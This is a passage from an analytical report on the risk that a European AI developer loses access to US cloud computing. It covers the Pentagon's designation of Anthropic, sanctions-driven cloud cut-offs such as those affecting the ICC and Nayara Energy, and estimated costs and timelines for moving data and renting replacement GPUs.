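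Other companies were more nervous. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the government's actions, and several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their ties to the company. One partner stopped using Claude for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Groups representing government contractors told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen".

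The cloud providers' behaviour supports the view that large American companies will resist government orders that hurt their business. But Anthropic had committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon alone. The French developer's 2,000 H100s earn its cloud provider perhaps $50 million a year, so that provider has much less reason to risk a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Two courts, two answers

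Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the February directives and the § 3252 designation on March 26, then ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond, which violated the Fifth.

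She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, because the section concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, and insisting openly on contract terms is not sabotage. The timing made the official explanation look like a pretext, since Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the decision. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

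Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

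The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

In September the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in operations, and it rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront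 enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 act, while the California ruling still protects Anthropic from the ban on all commercial activity. The California ruling matters more for the company's access to computing power. The Computer and Communications Industry Association called the appeals ruling troubling for contractors in general because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

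On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

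### Speed, notice and the limits of a lawsuit

The government gave Anthropic three days' warning of the Pentagon's action and no warning of the June directive. In both cases, it acted before the company could answer the evidence against it. Judge Lin thought this mattered in the Pentagon case because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to military copies of Claude. The appeals court saw no violation of due process, so even an American company cannot count on a hearing before the government acts.

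Lawsuits were slow compared with the government's orders. Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after it sued in California, which is fast for a federal case, but the June directive lasted only 18 days. In Washington, Anthropic lost after waiting 200 days for a decision.

The government could reverse the June directive fairly easily, because Anthropic still had the models and the machines to run them. A cloud cut-off might be harder to undo, since the provider could rent the accelerators to someone else in the meantime. Lost business is also slow to return. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin, so a successful rehearing might come too late to win much of it back.

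Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but the California court blocked the broadest measures before that happened. The government argued that the company had continued to speak freely and that its valuation had risen. Judge Lin replied that these facts reflected the protection her injunction had given the company.

A French developer would have less protection. Anthropic won in California largely on constitutional rights, which a foreign company with no presence in the United States could hardly invoke, and on an administrative law that does not apply to most export control decisions. US courts do sometimes hear claims from foreign companies with American business. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 2026 that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice before listing it as a Chinese military company, but left Hesai on the list while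 the Pentagon corrected its procedure. A developer that won a similar ruling against a cloud order might still be without cloud computing.

The events of 2026 therefore support the fourth premise more strongly than the Chinese cases alone do. The US government disabled the newest models of Anthropic, an American company, worldwide and tried to isolate it from its suppliers, both with little or no warning. The government has not yet made a hyperscaler cut off service to an AI developer based in an allied country, and the one threat that might have made Anthropic lose its cloud providers had no legal basis.

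## Sanctions and cut-offs chosen by cloud companies

Sanctions let the American government cut off a cloud customer more directly than export controls do, because sanctions cover services as well as goods. The government has used sanctions against a bank and a court in the Netherlands, an American ally. Cloud companies have also cut off customers when American law did not require it.

### How sanctions close an account

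Most American sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. An executive order defines who can be targeted, and the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of names. The sanctions also apply to any company at least half owned by listed persons.

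A cloud provider checks its customers against OFAC's sanctions list. When it finds a match, it has to stop serving the customer, freeze any of the customer's property it holds, and report that property to OFAC. These duties apply to "US persons", which include American companies and their foreign branches, whether the servers are in Virginia or Frankfurt. A hyperscaler's German subsidiary is usually a separate company and not a US person, but it could hardly run the service without its American parent's software and engineers.

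JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* puts the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also impose civil fines, even on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules.

OFAC makes exceptions through general licences, which anyone can use without applying. Some give companies a few months to end their dealings with a listed customer, and others let particular services continue.

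If OFAC listed the French developer, the hyperscaler would have to close the developer's account unless a licence allowed otherwise. Sanctions therefore provide the legal basis that the third premise needs and export controls lack. The listing would first require an executive order that covered the company, and no existing order seems aimed at ordinary French AI developers. But presidents issue these orders themselves, so the obstacle is mainly political.

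### Why companies stop more than the law requires

A provider risks prosecution if it keeps serving a listed customer, but loses only that customer's fees if it drops the customer unnecessarily. The fees for a few hundred email accounts are trivial. The French developer's account is worth perhaps $50 million a year, so a hyperscaler would have more reason to pay lawyers to look for a way to keep it.

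The rules are also vague. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of groups that support the International Criminal Court (ICC), told JusticeInfo that she and her colleagues ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Companies that cannot tell whether the law allows a service often stop providing it.

Large cloud companies also have a practical reason, according to law professor Christakis's *When Governments Pull the Plug* (2025). Their staff in many countries share the same software and support work, so it can be simplest to suspend a customer everywhere before checking which services are lawful. In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would shut off its design and document software in Venezuela because of an American executive order. Within weeks, it got a licence and restored the service. Designers could probably wait that long, but a live AI service would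 lose many of its users.

Even companies outside the United States may stop serving a customer before it is sanctioned. The Dutch cloud provider ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of American sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), a report in the Russian trade publication CNews. The report appeared in September 2026, more than two weeks before the United States put the court on its sanctions list. The American government can also sanction foreigners who help a listed person, so European cloud providers might be unwilling to take on the French developer after a listing.

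### Russian customers

Duffy recounts that within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle announced that they would accept no new Russian business. They did so voluntarily and continued to serve their existing customers in Russia.

In June 2024 the Treasury Department made part of this choice a legal duty. Its order, which took effect three months later, banned providing clients in Russia with IT consulting and design services, and with support and cloud services for business-management, design and manufacturing software. Duffy writes that the order compelled the hyperscalers to drop all their clients in Russia. If they did drop them all, they went further than it required.

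Russian companies began looking for replacements in 2022, when the country's digital ministry warned that data storage might run out in as little as six weeks. They were still short of capacity in 2025. Russia needed about 30,000 new data centre racks a year but was forecast to add only 4,600 that year. Some companies had what IT specialists called a "zoo" of Russian programs and improvised fixes that missed critical updates. Export controls added to the problems caused by losing American clouds, because they made servers and chips harder to buy.

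### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank with 93 employees in the Netherlands. Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78% of it, and the United States put Amsterdam Trade Bank on its sanctions list on April 6, 2022, according to bobwessels.nl, a Dutch website on insolvency law. A Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt on April 22, although it was still solvent. Microsoft had cut it off eight days earlier, according to the law firm VBK.

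Microsoft was only partly responsible for the collapse. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, from a trade finance magazine, reports that Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS had blocked the bank's accounts, and that another technology supplier had withdrawn its connection to the European payments system. The bank would probably have failed even with working email, because it could not make payments.

Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw its storage service from Amsterdam Trade Bank, but then quickly cooperated with the bankruptcy trustees, who needed the bank's records. Microsoft had already shut the bank's mailboxes, and it refused to give the trustees unrestricted access because it feared American sanctions, according to Techzine's *Microsoft hinders Amsterdam Trade Bank’s bankruptcy case*. It still refused after the trustees set up a foundation to separate the bank's business from its Russian owners.

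The trustees went to court and won an order requiring Microsoft to give them access or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. On May 5, three weeks after Microsoft's cut-off, OFAC issued *General License No. 32* (2022), which let companies wind down their dealings with the bank until July 12.

Amazon and Microsoft were subject to the same sanctions, so the law must have left them some choice about how to treat the customer. If a provider chose to close the French developer's account, and that account held the only copies of its model weights and checkpoints, the developer might have to sue to get them back before it could restart elsewhere.

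### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to the court's Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. At the time, the sanctions covered only Khan personally, so the court could still use American services.

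In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said that it had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft thus confirmed that Khan was disconnected from its services but did not say who disconnected the account.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 that it had been the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's", and compared the court to any organisation that manages its own users (*Oral evidence*, 2026). When a committee member said that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, Milward answered, "We did".

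Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's news summary *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that the court decides which of the court's users have access. Whoever closed the account, Khan lost it because of an American sanction, even though the court is in the Netherlands.

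In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. By September 2026 it had decided to stop using all IT systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026).

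On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself, having already sanctioned 17 people under the same order. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to act against the United States. American companies got six months to wind down their business with the court, according to *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026).

The same day, OFAC issued four licences, including one for telecommunications and enterprise software. The sanctions-tracking website Mr. Sanctions reproduces it in *October 9, 2026* (2026). The licence lets American IT companies continue to supply, develop and maintain such software for the court, with no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), an account of a Dutch newspaper report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. A State Department spokesperson said that sanctions often contain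 exceptions that serve American economic and security interests.

Even while trying to cripple the court, the US government made it possible for American software companies to keep selling to it. This supports the view that the government will hesitate to damage its own cloud industry. But an exception for enterprise software might not cover thousands of rented accelerators, and the government can withdraw a licence.

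Microsoft may have stopped serving the court before the sanctions began. Gert-Jan Alexander Knops, a defence lawyer at the court, said in September that Microsoft had ended its cooperation, according to Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026), which relies on the Russian agency TASS. This third-hand report is weak evidence. If the report is true, Microsoft ended services that the October licence would probably have allowed.

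European governments could respond with the blocking statute, an EU law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to activate it for the court before the wind-down period ends. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". Activating the statute would give a European supplier a legal reason to keep serving the court, but the supplier would then have to choose between breaking European law and risking American penalties. Knops doubts it would remove the risk for banks.

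### Nayara Energy

European Union sanctions can also lead to a cut-off. On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other office software. Nayara said it had received no notice and could not access its own data.

There is no public evidence that European officials told Microsoft to suspend Nayara's account. EU law forbids anyone in the EU from providing "economic resources" to a company on the sanctions list, and Christakis points out that services can count under the European Commission's guidance. He thinks Microsoft probably suspended the account because EU staff or infrastructure helped to run it. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions in a statement that S&P Global published.

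Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025), a journal on export controls and sanctions. Nayara then withdrew its case (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft said it was also talking to the EU about continuing the service, so it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit or the talks led Microsoft to restore the services.

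Nayara cut its refinery's output during the same period, mainly because ship owners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of space to store fuel, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Microsoft's cut-off disrupted Nayara's office work, but the wider sanctions caused most of the damage to its business.

The Nayara case counts against the argument that only American law matters. The sanctions were European, although Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian. A developer in India renting from an American hyperscaler would also be exposed to European law if the provider's European staff or data centres helped run the service. This adds little exposure for the French developer, which is already subject to European law.

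### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's cloud storage and AI services, without any known government order. Seven weeks earlier, on August 6, the Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft then hired a law firm to investigate. Microsoft's president told employees that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

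The investigators used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not read the customer's files. They found that the Israeli defence ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not see. A cloud company can therefore enforce its terms without inspecting customers' data, but it may need an outsider to alert it to a possible violation.

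Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use was permitted, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The ministry lost only the specified subscriptions and still buys Microsoft software, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

The unit seems to have lost little data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian as reporting that the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A customer cut off by one company's own choice can go to a competitor, but American sanctions would have required Amazon to refuse the unit too.

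### Refusing customers by country or owner

AI companies also refuse whole groups of customers under their own rules. These refusals concern access to finished models, not rented machines.

In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China and other places it did not officially serve that it would block their access to its programming interface from July 9. They had about two weeks to find another model. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, offered to help them switch. But Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through Azure.

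Anthropic had also barred users in China, but a Chinese company could still use Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by excluding any company in which owners from unsupported countries hold more than 50%, wherever the company operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's rule and the remote-access rule that BIS issued 14 months later can both exclude a subsidiary in Singapore because its parent is Chinese. If a Chinese company bought the French developer, the developer's engineers would lose access to Claude and, without a licence, to most of the cluster in Frankfurt.

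### Law, choice and AI developers

The table separates what the law required from what the companies chose.

| Customer | Legal compulsion | Company choice | AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Russian customers, 2022 | None | Four American companies stopped new sales | Mostly not |
| Existing Russian customers, 2024 | US sanctions on certain services | Whether to drop other services too | Mostly not |
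| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | US and British sanctions | How much notice to give, and whether to release data | No |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions on Khan | Disputed, since Microsoft says the court decided | No |
| ICC, 2026 | US sanctions, with an exception for enterprise software | Whether to leave early or use the exception | No |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions, with unclear effect in India | Microsoft suspended first and restored later | No |
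| Israeli military unit, 2025 | None known | Microsoft enforced its own terms | No, but it used AI services |
| OpenAI users in China, 2024 | No known order | OpenAI blocked them by location | Some |
| Chinese-owned users of Claude, 2025 | No known order | Anthropic excluded them by ownership | Some |

Most of these customers were not AI developers, and several lost email and office software rather than accelerators. The cases are still relevant because a provider can disable a rented cluster as easily as a mailbox. They show that a provider may act within days of a listing, that it may act before a licence arrives, and that it may cut off customers in countries allied with the United States.

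The cases are a poorer guide to how much damage a cut-off would do. Khan could open a new email account in an afternoon, while the French developer would have to find 2,000 available accelerators. However, the bank and the refiner also lost payments or shipping, which a developer would lose only if the government imposed full sanctions rather than just restricting its cloud service.

Courts outside the United States helped two of the customers. Nayara got its service back after suing, but Microsoft did not break American law by restoring it. The Dutch trustees won access to records despite American sanctions, for a bank that was already bankrupt. A French or German court could threaten the hyperscaler with fines, but the company's American managers might fear prosecution at home more than the fines.

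### Cut-offs that never become public

These cases became public in unusual ways. Trustees and a refiner went to court, journalists had inside sources, and governments published their sanctions. If a provider quietly turned away a start-up, there would be no such public evidence.

A provider that closes a customer's account has little reason to talk about it. When journalists asked about Khan, Microsoft said it could not comment further because of customer confidentiality. The customer may keep quiet too, since investors and other suppliers could be alarmed to learn that a large cloud company had closed its account. Refused applications are even harder to find, because a provider can reject a new customer without explaining why, or say that it has no free accelerators.

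Nobody can calculate how often cloud companies cut off customers for political or legal reasons, because neither the number of cut-offs nor the number of customers exposed to them is public. Christakis considers sanctions-driven suspensions of core digital services rare, but he can judge only from the cases that became known. News coverage may also make cut-offs seem more common than they are, since a dramatic case such as Khan's gets months of attention while uninterrupted service to millions of foreign customers gets none.

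The same problem makes it hard to compare providers. Microsoft appears in most of the cases above, but it also sells email and office software to a huge number of organisations, whose employees notice at once when their email stops. A neocloud that cancelled a contract for accelerators might attract no attention.

The fourth premise does not depend on how often cut-offs happen. The American government has used sanctions against two organisations in the Netherlands and against Russian customers but, as far as is publicly known, not against an AI developer in an allied country. The French developer can reasonably treat a cut-off as possible, but it has no probability estimate to help it decide how much to spend on a backup cluster.

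## How quickly a developer could move

The fifth premise is that a developer could not replace lost computing capacity in time. Changing provider involves several tasks, many of which can run at the same time, so the slowest one determines how long the move takes. For the French developer, the slowest task is usually finding 2,000 available accelerators, while copying its files takes days at most.

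### Moving the data

Suppose the developer is training a model with one trillion parameters. A checkpoint takes up about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training software needs high-precision copies and running averages as well as the parameters themselves. That makes 16 terabytes. A 100-gigabit connection carries 12.5 gigabytes a second:

16,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes

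The developer also has 5 petabytes of training data, old checkpoints and logs:

5,000,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, would transfer in less than three minutes. A connection rarely runs at full speed for days, but even at half speed everything would arrive in just over nine days. The developer could send the model and the latest checkpoint first and the old logs last.

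Cloud providers often charge customers an egress fee for taking data out. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, moving 5 petabytes costs $250,000. The developer's 2,000 H100s rent for about $131,500 a day at October's price, so the fee equals about two days' rent. Egress fees matter much more to a company that stores a lot of data and rents few accelerators.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, limits switching charges, including these fees, to the provider's own costs and bans them from January 12, 2027. As adopted in 2023, the act also limits the notice a provider can demand to two months. The provider must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

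The act does not cancel what a customer owes under a fixed-term contract, because its definition of switching charges excludes ordinary service fees and early termination penalties. It also does not ensure that another provider has GPUs available.

### Finding 2,000 accelerators

No index tracks waiting times for large clusters, but reports of what providers had available give some idea of them. The worst recent period was spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search for just 64 H100s or H200s in which half the providers were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A developer that lost 2,000 GPUs in April might have had to wait five months or more, unless another customer sublet it part of a cluster, as some were doing.

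By late November, GPUs had become easier to rent. SpaceX was offering about 50,000 Nvidia H200s for early 2027, 25 times as many GPUs as the French developer needs, because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on them, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). SpaceX had also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and brokers told the same outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

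The American restrictions on Chinese customers have freed some of this capacity. The head of one neocloud estimated that perhaps 1 gigawatt would return to the market, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, that would be at least 500,000 accelerators. The executive did not expect a serious glut. Prices were still well above their summer level. Renting a B200 chip cost $8.92 an hour by one index, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and $6.62 by another, up from $5.52.

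About 880 B200s could replace the developer's 2,000 H100s, judging by peak speed. They would cost between $51 million and $69 million a year at those two prices, compared with $48 million for the H100s at October's price. Renting 2,000 of SpaceX's H200s at the advertised $5 an hour would cost $88 million a year. A well-funded company could probably afford the increase for a year. A company that relies on income from selling access to its model would find it harder, because the prices users pay for AI have plunged while GPU rents have risen, as Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

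A reasonable guess is that finding a cluster of this size in December 2026 would take between a few weeks and three months if the developer could use American providers. If the Treasury had put the developer on its sanctions list, SpaceX and every other American company would have to turn it away, and the search would take longer.

### What a new provider asks for

If the developer chose to leave with a year remaining on a reservation for all 2,000 GPUs, it could owe its old provider up to $48 million, nearly 200 times the egress fee. If the provider closed the account instead, the developer's liability would depend on the contract and the reason for the closure. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) also lists private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A customer that moves part of its work elsewhere may fall short of that amount.

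New providers want commitments too. SemiAnalysis reports that most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year, and ideally two or three. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% in spring 2026 and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. A three-year contract for 2,000 H100s would cost $144 million at October's price. Some smaller AI laboratories were agreeing to contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance. The advance payment on a four-year contract for the same GPUs would be at least $38 million.

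The French developer also needs far more GPUs than most providers rent out by the hour, but it is a small customer beside the largest laboratories. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, signed four contracts in one quarter that averaged more than $1 billion each, with advance payments covering 50% to 60% of the related capital spending (金融界, *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会*, 2026). A provider that can choose its customers may prefer contracts like these to one worth $48 million a year.

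Contracted capacity may also arrive late. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reports that some of Nebius's data centres were behind schedule, although its revenue rose 571% in a year.

### Changing to another kind of chip

The developer could widen its search by accepting other accelerators. Moving from H100s to newer Nvidia GPUs is fairly easy because both use the same programming platform, CUDA. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips use different software, so engineers have to replace the routines they tuned for Nvidia's hardware and divide the model among the chips differently. Then they have to check that training still works, because small differences in rounding can add up over weeks.

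DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seems to have found it too difficult to move training from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help. After persistent technical problems, it went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference. DeepSeek has very capable engineers and had strong political reasons to succeed, so a smaller company should not expect to change chips in the middle of a training run.

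Inference is easier to adapt, but errors can still occur. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. In September 2025 it explained that three bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. Two of the bugs arose on its TPU servers, although Anthropic had years of experience with TPUs by then. One of those two came from a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

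Even chips from one manufacturer do not always combine well. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, and rented the site to Anthropic instead. The French developer therefore could not train on 200 spare GPUs from each of ten providers as if they were one cluster. It could use them for inference, because each copy of the model works independently.

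### Rebuilding the service around the model

Besides a model and GPUs, a live service needs user accounts, encryption keys, firewalls and monitoring, all of which the developer would have to recreate and test. Business customers may have private network connections to the old provider or security settings that accept traffic only from its addresses. The customers' engineers would have to change these, and each customer would do so on its own schedule.

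Some customers must also agree to the new provider. Under European data protection law, a company that processes personal data for its customers has to tell them before it brings in another subcontractor and give them a chance to object. DeepL, a German translation company, told its paying customers in April 2026 that it would start using Amazon's cloud as well as its own servers (Kaltheuner and Saari, *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, 2026). In an emergency, many customers would probably agree quickly, but a bank might want to see a security audit first.

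A developer that keeps its status page and customer list outside its main cloud can more easily tell users what has happened if its account is closed. When Microsoft's Azure failed in October 2025, the outage also affected some of the pages Microsoft uses to report outages, according to Ramzanali's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

A developer that leaves a hyperscaler can also lose a sales channel. Large companies often buy software through Amazon's online marketplace because Amazon is already an approved supplier.

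A company that builds its product on someone else's model may also find that European clouds don't offer that model. Kaltheuner and Saari point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google distribute their models through the three big American clouds and largely bypass European ones. When their article came out in June 2026, the largest model offered by the German provider IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, from mid-2024. A start-up that moved there would have to accept a weaker model or keep buying a better one from an American company. This matters less to the French developer, which owns its model and can run it on any suitable machine.

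### The move with no notice, 30 days and 90 days

The damage from a cut-off depends on how long the move takes and how much warning the developer gets. Suppose the French developer uses 400 of its GPUs for the live service and 1,600 for training.

The live service is easier to move. In an 8-bit version, the trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte and fits on two servers with eight H100s each. Running 25 copies takes 25 pairs of servers, which could come from several providers. If the developer can find only half of those servers, it can compress the model further and run each copy on one server, with some loss of quality and speed.

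As rough estimates, the developer is assumed to need two weeks to restore the live service in December's market, and 75 days to find and test a new training cluster. In the market of spring 2026, those times rise to 45 days and 165 days. The interruption lasts for the time needed minus the notice given, or zero if the notice is longer.

| Notice | Live service down, December 2026 | Training stopped, December 2026 | Live service down, spring 2026 | Training stopped, spring 2026 |
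|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 75 days | 45 days | 165 days |
| 30 days | 0 | 45 days | 15 days | 135 days |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 days |

With 90 days' notice in December's market, neither training nor the live service stops. In every other case training stops for longer, but losing the live service does damage sooner. Two weeks offline would drive away many users. Two and a half months without training delays the next model, which could be serious in such a fast-moving industry, but the developer pays no rent for the missing cluster.

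If the provider closed the account without notice, the developer's losses would depend mostly on where it kept copies of its checkpoints. Sending a 16-terabyte checkpoint to another provider every day would cost $800 a day at 5 cents a gigabyte, or $292,000 a year, plus storage. The developer would then lose at most a day of training. If the only copies were in the closed account, it might have to repeat the whole run. That would take 90 days on 1,600 H100s and cost about $9.5 million at October's price. The developer also could not restore its live service, even if it found 400 GPUs, until it recovered the weights from the provider.

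With 30 days, the developer can copy all its data in the first week or so and spend the rest of the month moving the live service. It can avoid an interruption by running the old and new services side by side and transferring customers gradually, if the GPUs are available, as they probably would be in December 2026. The developer should put the live service first, even if its engineers would rather save the training run.

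With 90 days' notice, a developer could finish a 90-day training run on the old cluster. That would also be enough time to find a new cluster in December's market. But notice given in April 2026 would have run out in July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Real notice periods have varied at least this much. Anthropic had none in June, data centres with Chinese customers had 90 days in November, and American companies that dealt with the International Criminal Court had six months.

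The fifth premise therefore holds for the French developer's live service if a cut-off comes without warning. For training, it holds if accelerators are scarce but is otherwise doubtful. A frontier laboratory that needed several hundred thousand accelerators could not replace them within 90 days, whether or not they were scarce.

### How often customers actually switch

Competition authorities have studied switching between clouds for years. Ramzanali lists inquiries in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, and names high switching costs as one of five features that weaken competition in the cloud market. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

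That figure could mean that customers are trapped or that most of them are satisfied. It also mainly describes ordinary business computing. A company that has built its accounts, databases and website from one provider's ready-made services may have to rewrite much of its software to leave. The French developer rents bare machines and runs its own programs on them, so it has less to rewrite. But it needs scarce chips, while a company moving a database can find an ordinary server almost anywhere.

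DeepL's move towards an American cloud is one of the few documented moves by a European AI developer. DeepL had made processing on its own servers a selling point. Kaltheuner and Saari explain that its large customers wanted the same fast service everywhere, which became more important as DeepL moved into live voice translation. A data centre in southern Sweden could not provide this worldwide, and in their view no European cloud could have met DeepL's needs. They also argue that contracts and other forms of lock-in would keep some cloud customers from switching even if all clouds were technically compatible.

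DeepL could plan its move and went to a company with machines around the world. A developer that had to leave Amazon in a hurry would be leaving such a company, so DeepL's move is little evidence of how long that would take. It does suggest that a cluster in one country, even with enough GPUs, would be a poor substitute for a hyperscaler for a European developer with customers on several continents.

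### Using several clouds

Many large developers already use more than one cloud, which seems to counter the fifth premise. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software can move work between them. If one supplier failed, the others could keep Claude running.

Replacing a supplier takes time, even for Anthropic. Its two contracts with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so the capacity could be gone by the end of May 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). Anthropic also has $213.8 billion of arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, but it expects only $4.3 billion of that spending by the end of September 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic,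 Amended*, 2026). It would probably cope, because its firm commitments with other suppliers are much larger and it has just given up 50,000 H200s, but a smaller laboratory with the same gap might not.

Using several clouds costs a smaller developer more, relative to its size. It has to maintain separate security settings and a copy of its data on each cloud, and it loses the discounts for spending everything with one provider. After January 2027, the Data Act will still let providers charge customers who use two clouds at once for the cost of moving data between them.

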